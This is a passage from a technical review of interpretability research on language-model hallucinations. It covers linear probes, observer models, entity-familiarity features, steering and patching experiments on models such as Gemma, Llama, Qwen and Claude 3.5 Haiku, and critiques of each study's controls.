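Scoring each answer only by how far its activations lie along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A linear rule that also accounted for how the activations vary together reached 0.920, and a linear probe using all the activations reached 0.952. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe. For these datasets, detectors more elaborate than a linear probe are therefore unnecessary, and their complexity isn't evidence of a complex mechanism.

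When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. This result follows from the arithmetic, though they take it as confirmation that the direction is necessary for detection. Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) for false answers and (1, 1) for correct ones. The difference is (2, 0), and removing that direction leaves only the second number, whose average is 1 in both classes. Any weighted sum of what remains has the same average for false and correct answers. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, then fits best with all its weights at zero, so it can only guess. The same would happen with any other labels, such as "mentions a cat". A non-linear classifier could still succeed, so testing one after the removal would be more informative.

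An average difference also doesn't show what caused it. If the false answers in a dataset contain more names or fewer hedges than the true ones, the average activations will differ for that reason. Lee and colleagues checked only for length, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61. That rules out length as the main explanation, but not vocabulary or style.

The directions for different datasets had little in common. The average cosine between them was 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that contained different categories of question. Lee and colleagues argue that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of writing false answers, so directions that track writing style would show the same pattern. Having two groups independently write the same type of false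 answer would help distinguish the explanations.

They found that shifting Qwen's activations along δ changed how truthfully it answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. This is causal evidence, but it comes from one dataset, in which the model chose from supplied answers.

The most important result for own-output data comes from a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 447 of 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly and 370 falsely. The direction δ, which Lee and colleagues had found with supplied answers, detected the model's own false answers no better than guessing (AUROC 0.477). The average difference for the model's own answers was nearly orthogonal to δ (cosine −0.095). It would therefore have been wrong to call δ the mechanism behind Qwen's own hallucinations. A full probe on supplied answers had reached an AUROC of 0.943, though part of that gap comes from comparing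 a full probe with a single direction. The test covers only one model and one dataset, but it supports PARALLAX's warning without depending on PARALLAX's figures.

Detectors with the same name can also produce different results. SAPLMA is a small neural network in this study, where it scored 0.93 on HaluEval's dialogues, but a logistic regression in PARALLAX, where it scored 0.54 on HaluEval's questions.

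### Detecting another model's hallucinations

A probe that detects the process that produced an error should need the activations of the model that made the error. Two studies from October 2026 tested probes on an observer, a different model that reads the finished text.

Rathmayr and colleagues gave each observer a document, a question and an answer from RAGTruth. They averaged the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens and trained a logistic regression to predict human labels from these averages. Four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers from the six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers. These scores are partly due to pooling models with very different hallucination rates, from 9% to 56%. When AUROC was computed for each of the six models separately and then averaged, the best observer scored 0.857.

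The controls were better than most. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but the best probe still scored 0.881 among answers of similar length. A probe at the last token before the answer scored 0.52, so the question and document alone weren't enough to predict hallucination. Excluding the answers from one of the six models and all the test prompts from training changed the AUROC by an average of only 0.003.

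They also compared the probe with LettuceDetect, a strong text-only detector. It is a much smaller language model that two of them, Kovács and Recski, had trained earlier to mark unsupported passages. It scored 0.864, 0.03 below the best probe. A good text classifier can therefore achieve most of the probe's performance on RAGTruth, although LettuceDetect has internal activations of its own and differs from the observers in several ways.

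*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) used a separate observer a year before Rathmayr and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work that had. A version of GPT-4.1 wrote the false statements in the paper's news summaries on request. Probes on an observer achieved F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on these summaries, where F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are false with the share of false texts flagged. Because the errors were deliberate, the probes must have been detecting something in the text, not a failure of recall in the writer. Baselines that looked for new words or names scored about 15 points lower, so the probes weren't relying on those alone.

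In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compare an observer directly with the model that wrote the answers, which none of the experiments above do. They tried to find the first token of each hallucination in Mistral-7B's answers from RAGTruth, using activations from either Mistral or SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination, so they used a score on which guessing gets 0.005 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

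| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM (uses neighbouring tokens) | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with rules for valid sequences of labels | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules for valid sequences of labels | 0.043 | 0.079 |

SmolLM2's activations gave better results with three of the five classifiers, and its best score was slightly higher than Mistral's. With 57 targets and only one training run per classifier, these differences could be due to chance, but the results show no large advantage for Mistral's own activations. Gupta and Buscaldi also found that ten randomly chosen modules in SmolLM2 worked at least as well in most respects as the ten they had selected for detecting SmolLM2's own hallucinations. Being able to detect a hallucination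 from a layer's activations is therefore poor evidence that it arises in that layer.

### What an outside reader's success implies

A probe on SmolLM2 has no access to Mistral's weights or internal processing, so it can use only the text and what SmolLM2 has learned about language and the world. If that is enough to match a probe on Mistral, the Mistral probe may be using the same information. The Mistral probe's success is then about as likely whether or not Mistral has an internal hallucination signal, so it provides little evidence for one.

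The observers may be recognizing false content rather than relying on superficial cues. On RAGTruth, the document is part of the input, so a capable reader can notice that an answer contradicts it. Without a document, a reader who knows that Bryan Robson was Manchester United's longest-serving captain can reject "Roy Keane". In both cases the probe detects falsehood, which is useful in practice but doesn't explain why the answering model produced the false answer.

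The same reasoning applies to the effect of model size. Lee and colleagues found that detection improved with model size, with AUROC on TruthfulQA rising from about 0.87 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.98 at 70 billion. They conclude that the signal becomes clearer as models grow. But all of these models were processing supplied answers, and larger models process text better, so we'd expect this result even if none of them had a signal related to its own errors.

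Equal scores don't prove that the answering model lacks such a signal. Two probes can reach the same AUROC in different ways, and a probe at the wrong layer or token may miss information that is there.

### Information that only the answering model has

A model's activations might show whether it recalled a fact, which an outsider can't tell from the question alone. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little sign of this. Given only the question, Qwen and Llama models predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations from other model families that had given the same answer. This is evidence that models have private information about their behaviour in general, but not specifically about their false answers.

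Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that agreement between models hides private information. They trained probes on activations at the end of the question to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on another model did about as well as probes on the model itself for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so activations that help predict whether Gemma will answer correctly also help predict whether Llama will.

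They therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the answering model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew in the later layers, which is consistent with it coming from factual recall. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

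This test puts the outside model at a disadvantage by design, because on the selected questions any sign that it can answer correctly points to the wrong prediction. The gap is therefore better evidence that models contain some private information about their factual knowledge than of how much they contain. It is still the best evidence among these studies that a probe can detect something specific to the answering model.

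A more direct comparison would have two models answer the same few thousand factual questions without documents. Researchers would then train four probes, using each model's activations to predict each model's errors, with the same training answers and the same number of layers to choose from. Testing both directions matters because one model's activations may be better for predicting errors in general. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma was the best outside model in seven of nine factual comparisons. If each model's activations predict its own errors better than the other model's activations do, a general advantage for one model can't explain both results.

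Researchers should also check whether the answering model's activations add anything to an outside model's. For example, suppose a probe on the outside model has an AUROC of 0.85, and adding the answering model's activations raises it to 0.90. The increase could come from information that only the answering model has, or just from the knowledge of a second model. To distinguish these, researchers could add a third model's activations instead. If those also raised the AUROC to 0.90, the answering model's activations would have no special value.

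RAGTruth would allow a first version of this test, because the weights of four of its six models are public. Those four wrote 1,800 of the 2,700 test answers. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train probes on these models' own activations. However, any reader can check the answers against the documents, so private information is more likely to make a difference on questions asked without documents.

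## Intervening on the model: the case of recognised names

A model's activations can contain a signal that has no effect on its answers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked four models about 240 real and 80 invented Polish people and cities, five times each. Probes on the activations at the end of the question separated real names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. But three of the four models (Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B) never refused, even in the 400 answers that each gave about invented names, so whatever their activations encode about unfamiliar names didn't make them decline.

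Researchers have repeatedly used interventions to test one explanation of fabrication. It holds that a model trained as an assistant declines to answer by default, and that recognising the name in a question stops it from declining. The model would then fabricate an answer when it recognises the name but lacks the requested fact.

### Three ways to change a signal

Let x be the activations at one position and d a direction of length 1, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers mostly use three kinds of edit:

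- **Steering** adds a fixed amount α of the direction: x′ = x + αd.
- **Setting** gives the feature a chosen value, often one copied from another prompt: x′ = x + (chosen value − current value)d.
- **Removing** takes out everything along the direction: x′ = x − (d·x)d. Researchers can also edit the model's weights so that no component ever writes along d.

Steering with a large α adds a signal along d but also weakens every other signal at that position. Suppose α is twice the length of x, and d is at right angles to x. The new activations are √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, times as long as the old ones. The model rescales activations to a standard size before attention heads and feed-forward neurons use them, so the other signals reach those components at 45% of their usual strength.

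### The procedure

Before intervening, researchers should write down which answers they expect to change, and how, because almost any change can look like a success without a written prediction. If an "unknown name" feature causes refusals, raising its activation should turn answers about famous people into refusals, and lowering it should turn refusals about invented people into fabrications.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) selected features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models, then changed them one at a time. When they changed the features at the tokens of the question or the answer options, the model's preference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one shifted more than it did with random features. But the direction of the shift varied when they reworded the prompt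 or reordered the options, and the chosen answer rarely changed. A researcher who had predicted only a larger effect than that of random features would have called the selected features a cause of error.

Researchers also have to both raise and lower the signal, because raising it shows only that the model can respond to it, not that the signal normally causes the behaviour.

Testing several steering strengths guards against a lucky choice of the strength, α. *Do I Know This Entity?* gives Gemma 2 2B's reply at each strength when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. With no steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At α = 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find him. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word. A researcher who tried only one strength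 could therefore report a refusal or a fabrication, depending on whether it was 200 or 500.

To give the edit strengths a scale, researchers should also record the feature's values on ordinary prompts and report which edits fall outside that range. Edits outside the range may produce refusals through a mechanism that the model never normally uses.

Adding random directions of equal length at the same layer and positions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. Using only a few leaves room for chance, since a chosen direction no different from ten random ones would still have the largest effect 9% of the time. The random edits must also leave the text readable. At the strengths where Brzezinka's familiarity direction had its full effect, three random directions of equal length produced no refusals, but every output failed a basic check for coherent Polish. Gibberish can't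 contain a refusal, so this control provides little evidence about whether the familiarity direction is special. Fairer comparisons would use weaker random edits, or features that are active on the same questions but unrelated to names.

All of this requires held-out questions, which played no part in choosing the feature or the strength. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 features per layer, and among so many, some will fit any small set of questions by chance. The researchers set aside about a fifth of their questions for the interventions.

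The last step is to measure side effects: correct answers, false answers and refusals on questions that the model could already answer, and the fluency of the text. The content of the new answers also needs checking. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, switched off 200 features in Qwen3.6-27B, or 0.3% of those available, and found an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of random sets of the same size. A language-model judge found that wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. The specific effect of the edit was therefore to make the model confabulate, although it had seemed to improve the model's judgment about when to answer. The starting accuracy of 8% is also oddly low for entities that the model was supposed to know.

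### Finding the features

*Do I Know This Entity?* is the main source for the claim that language models have features for known and unknown names. The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models to complete statements about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. As in WACK, they dropped everything in between, which makes the two groups easier to separate than they would be in ordinary use.

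The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough. Films had six attributes, including genre, while players had three (birthplace, birth date and teams), so a film had more chances to count as known through lucky guesses.

They then looked at the last token of each name. For every feature, they calculated

separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

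and the reverse for features that detect unknown names. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its worst result. A feature that scored 0.9 on films but 0.1 on songs would therefore lose to one that scored 0.5 on everything. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

The best features came from the middle layers and worked across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown feature was active for 53% and the known feature for 6%. So the unknown feature missed nearly half of the songs, though some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

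An unfamiliar name usually contains improbable tokens, so the features might only be responding to how improbable a token is. The researchers tested this on a large collection of web text by comparing each feature's activity with the probability the model gave the token. The correlations were 0.07 for the known feature and 0.00 for the unknown one, which makes that explanation unlikely.

### Steering towards refusal

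The researchers found the features in the base model, which only continues text, then tested them in the chat version, which Google had trained to admit ignorance. For 100 questions about unknown entities, they added the "unknown entity" feature at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the instruction. They set its strength to about twice the length of the activation vectors.

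Gemma 2 2B then refused almost every question, for all four types of entity. When the researchers instead edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction, refusals fell sharply. For comparison, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern more weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the unknown direction raised refusals and removing it lowered them.

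The evidence for the known feature is weaker. Adding it reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, though, adding it made Gemma invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom the model had declined to discuss. The experiments mostly showed that unfamiliarity can switch refusal on, whereas the misfire explanation depends on familiarity switching it off.

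The study followed the procedure well on random controls, held-out questions and moving the signal in both directions. Its main weakness was the size of the edits.

### Using values that occur naturally

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the same two features in Gemma 2 2B at values the model produces by itself. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and refusals rose from 33% to 79%.

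On another 400 questions, they changed the unknown feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its normal values raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the extreme value reached in the original steering raised them by 12 points, about a quarter of the original 46-point rise. The rest probably came from steering the later tokens as well, though the two sets of questions were different.

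Che and Li showed that edits of normal size can have a large effect, which rules out one explanation for this null result. When they set a direction for refusing instructions in general to its average value for refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points.

They also swapped values between questions. They paired 148 questions about known entities with similar ones about unknown entities. The model refused 41 more of the unknown ones, a gap of 27.7 points. For each signal they calculated two shares:

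installed share = (rise in refusals about known names when the signal takes its "unknown" value) / gap

removed share = (fall in refusals about unknown names when the signal takes its "known" value) / gap

A signal that carried the whole difference between the two groups would score 1 on both.

| Signal | Model | Installed share | Removed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
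| Known feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 features for singular and plural | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the unknown feature, the shares amount to a net change of five questions out of 41 when it is installed and three when it is removed. For the known feature, they amount to two when it is installed and eight when it is removed. None of these four results differed reliably from zero. The last row comes from a different task, choosing between "is" and "are", and shows that a set of features can pass both tests.

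The average-difference directions did better, so familiarity probably does affect refusal, but through more than the two published features. In Llama, giving a famous name the "unknown" value reproduced nearly all of the extra refusals, but giving an unfamiliar name the "known" value prevented almost none. Other parts of the network may carry the same information. If Che and Li had run only the first test, they would have concluded that this direction was close to being the mechanism.

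An experiment with abbreviations gives the clearest result for the known feature. Models answer more accurately about *Battlefield Play4Free* than about "BFP4F", though both name the same game. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the last token of the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The improvement therefore came from activations at that token other than this feature's.

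These tests don't overturn everything in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Editing one token is a much smaller change than removing a direction everywhere. Che and Li lowered refusals by 6 points when they edited the general refusal direction at a single position, and by 45 points when they removed it from every layer and position. So the fall in refusals after the weight edit could be genuine even though removal at one token did little. But removing a direction from the whole network also affects anything else that uses it.

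### Attention and wrong answers

*Do I Know This Entity?* also looks at how recognition might affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they raise the scores of words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". They give more weight to known names than to unknown ones.

Adding the unknown feature reduced that attention, even for famous names, and adding the known feature increased it. The Gemma edits were smaller than those used for refusals (α = 100 instead of 400 to 550). The researchers compared each feature with ten random features on 100 prompts and counted how many it beat by a statistically significant margin, averaged over the later heads.

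| Model | Known feature raised attention more | Unknown feature lowered attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown feature did beat nine of ten. So the effect on attention is fairly consistent, though the best detector of unknown names isn't always the one that produces it. Lower attention to a name would plausibly make recall harder, but these comparisons measured attention, not whether the answers became false.

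The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown feature reduced this preference for known entities, and steering with the known feature increased it slightly for unknown ones. The features therefore somewhat influence the model's answers about its own knowledge, but those answers were poor even without steering.

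To predict false answers, the researchers searched for a new feature in an older model, the chat version of Gemma 2B. They removed refusals and looked at a token between the question and the answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it activates on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to track missing information. But it isn't one of the recognition features, and the researchers didn't test whether changing it would prevent errors. This result shows that the model's activations contain some information that helps predict false answers, but it gives little support to the idea that recognised names cause those answers.

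### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward neurons, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For one prompt at a time, they traced how these features raised or lowered one another and, ultimately, the score of the next word. The substitute is imperfect, so they treat each trace as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the real model. They got a satisfying trace for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

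One prompt contained a deliberately obscure name, Michael Batkin, and a question about which sport he plays. When the model ran as a plain text predictor, it continued a sentence about him with "Pickleball". In its usual role as an assistant, it generated an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him.

In the trace, a group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. This group is on by default because features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate it. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

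The interventions mostly agreed with this picture:

- Raising the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.
- Lowering them in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. Raising the known-answer features made it invent one, and stronger edits had stronger effects.

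But raising the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The edits also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method holds some of the edited activations fixed through the earlier layers, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects on other features will appear, so they rightly put more weight on changes in what the model writes.

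The Haiku and Gemma results support different parts of the account. In Haiku, familiarity suppressed refusal, but unfamiliarity alone couldn't produce it. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown feature readily produced refusals, but the known feature barely reduced them. The models and methods differ, so both findings could be correct, but neither model yet provides good evidence for the whole account.

### The paper that Karpathy didn't write

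When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy isn't one of its authors. Lindsey and colleagues explain the error as a misfire in which recognising Karpathy's name activated several of the known-answer and known-entity features, though more weakly than in the Jordan question. These features then suppressed the "can't answer" group, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers.

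Lowering the features far enough made the model refuse. This is better evidence than making it invent facts about Batkin, because here the model gave the false answer without any intervention. But lowering the same features also made the model hesitate about Michael Jordan, where its answer was correct. The intervention would probably push any answer towards a refusal, so it can't show that these features were wrongly active before this error.

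The experiments support the claim that features related to familiarity can shift a model between answering and refusing. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that natural hallucinations arise because those features misfire, but they infer this from one example and introduce it with "perhaps". Nobody has reported how often such misfires precede errors in an unselected sample of questions.

Such a test would need questions the model can't answer, chosen without looking at its replies. Suppose the model fabricates answers to 400 of 1,000 such questions and refuses the other 600. If the known-answer features are strongly active before 320 of the fabrications (80%) but only 60 of the refusals (10%), the misfire account's prediction holds. If they are instead active before 450 of the refusals (75%), the 80% is very weak evidence for the account. Researchers could then take the 320 fabrications and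 lower the features' activation to the level typical before refusals. If 160 became refusals, and random edits of the same size changed almost none, the misfire would explain about 40% of the fabrications in the sample.

Brzezinka comes closest to this comparison, in a small study of athletes with Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models that refuses. If the misfire account is right, the obscure and invented athletes that the model answers questions about should score higher on familiarity than those it refuses to answer about. A measure of familiarity taken from the activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, which was not reliably better than guessing. For famous athletes, the same measure predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.96. Low familiarity therefore seems to explain some needless refusals, but the study found no clear evidence that high familiarity explains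 the fabrications. Each group had only 42 athletes, and other features might be better predictors.

Even a confirmed misfire would leave many fabrications unexplained. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM answered every question about invented names in Brzezinka's test, so they had no default refusal for a familiar name to switch off. The work on relational linearity found that how often models refuse, when they do refuse, also depends on the relation in the question.

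### Other models and languages

Brzezinka's interventions on Gemma-4-12B had much larger effects than the correlations would suggest. Brzezinka used the average difference in activations between famous athletes and the rest as the familiarity direction, and added it at 13 strengths. Shifting the activations for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Shifting those for obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently invented biographies. This is stronger evidence that familiarity can suppress refusal than the known feature provided in Gemma 2 2B.

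The edits were also smaller. The largest one needed was about 39% of the activations' length, and 13% was enough to eliminate refusals. But Brzezinka applied them at every position, including while the model was generating its answer, and tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it. The study therefore shows that the direction can control refusal but, as Brzezinka states, not that the model's own familiarity signal does.

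The size of such effects depends on the model family. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for refusals due to missing knowledge made models refuse questions they would otherwise have answered. Refusals increased most in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and least in Gemma models. In Qwen3.6-27B, Vicentino found a single feature that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not change whether the model refused appropriately.

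An informal forum report describes a small test of the base version of Gemma 2 2B in English and Arabic. The test boosted 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin in a sentence about Batkin's sport. In English, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at twice the original activity, then fell to 1.6% at five times. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at the original activity, then fell to 5.2% at twice that. At three times the original activity, the most probable next word was German.

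The author interprets the English result as a hallucination caused by recognition. But the features active for Jordan presumably include some for basketball, so the edit may have supplied the answer directly. Switching the same features off in the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 points, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it almost as much. The Arabic tests used only three pairs of names, and the experiments used a base model, which had no refusal behaviour to suppress. The report is a useful warning about overly strong edits, but its evidence about recognition is weak in both languages.

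*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that does the opposite of what the default-refusal account predicts. The direction separates invented names from real ones by 6.9 times the average gap for 2,000 random directions. Yet for invented names, it lowers the scores of words that would begin a refusal, such as "fictional", and raises the score of "The", which tends to open a fabricated answer. These are only its direct contributions to the next word's score, but steering this model towards "unknown name" to get more refusals might produce more fabrications instead.

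## Testing accounts of failed recall, ignored documents and invented calculations

The account based on recognised names explains why a model answers when it should decline, but explains little about where the false content comes from. Other explanations attribute the false content to a failure in recalling a fact, copying from a document or doing a calculation. These explanations should predict behaviour that researchers haven't yet examined, because it's much easier to fit an explanation to errors already on record. For instance, if a model retrieved the right fact and then picked the wrong one, a slight change to the question should often correct the answer.

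### Two ways for recall to fail

According to earlier research on factual recall, a model completes "The capital of Australia is" in two steps. Feed-forward neurons in the lower and middle layers add facts about Australia at the position of its name. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the capital from those facts and bring it to the end of the prompt. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model hallucinates when either step fails. It may retrieve too little about the subject, or retrieve the right answer but select a wrong one.

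The researchers built about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written templates for each relation, and kept only relations in which each subject has a single answer. They counted an answer as false if the model's most probable capitalised token didn't begin the correct answer. Llama-2-7B got 50% right, Pythia-6.9B 25% and GPT-J 27%. This rule has no category for refusals, and the researchers didn't check whether a model could answer the same question under another prompt.

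To sort the errors, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the output of a component in the middle of the network and so ranks the whole vocabulary. They applied it to the feed-forward output of every layer at the last token of the subject's name. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it. Otherwise they attributed the error to missing knowledge. By this test, failed selection accounts for 78% of Llama-2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's.

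With 32 layers to check, the correct answer can easily reach the top 1% in at least one of them by chance. If the layers ranked tokens at random and independently, this would happen 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers aren't independent, which lowers that figure, but a common word such as "France" may rank high for many subjects, which would raise it. Ranking a wrong answer of the same type, such as another country, would show how often wrong answers also reach the top 1%.

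The percentages also imply that Llama-2 gave wrong answers to about 44% of the questions for which it had supposedly retrieved the answer. In the WACK experiments, models got only 4% to 24% of known questions wrong. The models and prompts differ, but the gap suggests that the 1% threshold counts some missing facts as retrieved.

### Causal mediation analysis in three runs

The logit lens only observes. To test which components cause the errors, Yu and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one component. They measured how strongly the model preferred its false answer:

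y = log [ p(false answer) / p(correct answer) ]

Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.1. Then y is log 4, or 1.39. The analysis has three runs:

1. **Original run.** The model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers record y and the output of every component.
2. **Noisy run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name. Most noise is useless, so they keep only the samples that move the model towards the correct answer. If Sydney falls to 0.1 and Canberra rises to 0.2, y becomes −0.69.
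3. **Patched run.** They repeat the original prompt but replace one component's output with its value from the noisy run. If both cities now have a probability of 0.2, y is 0. Replacing this one output has produced two thirds of the total change from 1.39 to −0.69.

The component's indirect effect is the change in y between the original and patched runs. Averaging this effect over many prompts and noise samples shows which layers matter at which positions.

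The paper is inconsistent on two details. In one sentence, the third run copies values from the original run into the noisy one, but the formula fits the opposite direction, as described above. The paper also describes the retained noise as making the model prefer the correct answer, but its cutoff of y below 1 allows the false answer to be up to 2.7 times as probable as the correct one.

For errors attributed to missing knowledge, the largest effects came from patching lower-layer feed-forward neurons at the subject's name. For errors attributed to selection, they came from patching upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt. The errors were sorted using only the logit lens, so patching could have given a different result. The agreement between the two methods is therefore evidence that the two groups differ.

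The noise experiment is weaker evidence about what went wrong in each group. Noise can't give a model a fact it never stored. If swapping in a noisy value lowers y in the missing-knowledge group, the original value was probably pushing the model towards the false answer, which is different from failing to supply the correct one. The ratio y hides this difference because it falls whenever the false answer becomes less probable, even if the correct one becomes no more probable. Reporting the two probabilities separately would distinguish the two cases.

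### Outward signs of the two faults

Yu and colleagues also looked for differences that don't depend on the logit lens, to check that the two categories weren't an artifact of their method. The table gives averages over the three models. Association is the product of the subject's and the answer's representations before any layer has acted on them, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

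| Sign | Missing knowledge | Wrong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with correct answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with false answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that left the false answer in place | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy | 4.54 | 4.76 |

The noise result fits the account best. If the model has already retrieved the correct answer, a small disturbance should often bring it out. The correct answer appeared in 55% of the noise samples, compared with 14% when knowledge was missing. However, the researchers offered this reasoning after seeing the numbers and qualified it with "probably".

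The entropy result contradicts the account. A model that lacks knowledge should be less certain, and according to the text it was. But the table shows higher entropy, which means less certainty, for the wrong-selection errors, so either the table or the text is wrong. The difference is also small, and it's hard to tell whether it is meaningful without the spread of the values.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to raise the score of the correct answer in the feed-forward outputs and to favour it over the false one in the attention outputs. They trained on questions that a model had got wrong and tested on paraphrases of them. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 then answered 47.6% of the paraphrases correctly and kept 95.5% of its previously correct answers, compared with 41.8% and 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The result is useful for correcting models, but the training supplied the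 correct answers, so it doesn't show that the original faults lay in those layers. Applying the same training to other layers would have been an informative control.

### Later evidence on failed recall

Later work supports the general division better than it supports the proposed locations. Simhi and colleagues found that an instruction to be factual corrected far more errors made despite having the relevant knowledge than errors made from lacking it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, missing facts explained few of the errors made by two frontier models. If selection errors correspond to failed recall, this small share continues a pattern in Yu and colleagues' results, where GPT-J, which they describe as the weakest in general knowledge, had twice as large a share of missing-knowledge errors as Pythia.

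*Do I Know This Entity?* found fact-copying heads in Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that the upper-layer step exists in a newer model. But the "unknown entity" feature reduced attention to the name. This makes the two faults harder to separate, since a signal about missing knowledge can weaken selection. Yu and colleagues had similarly found that attention failed to favour the correct answer in both groups of errors.

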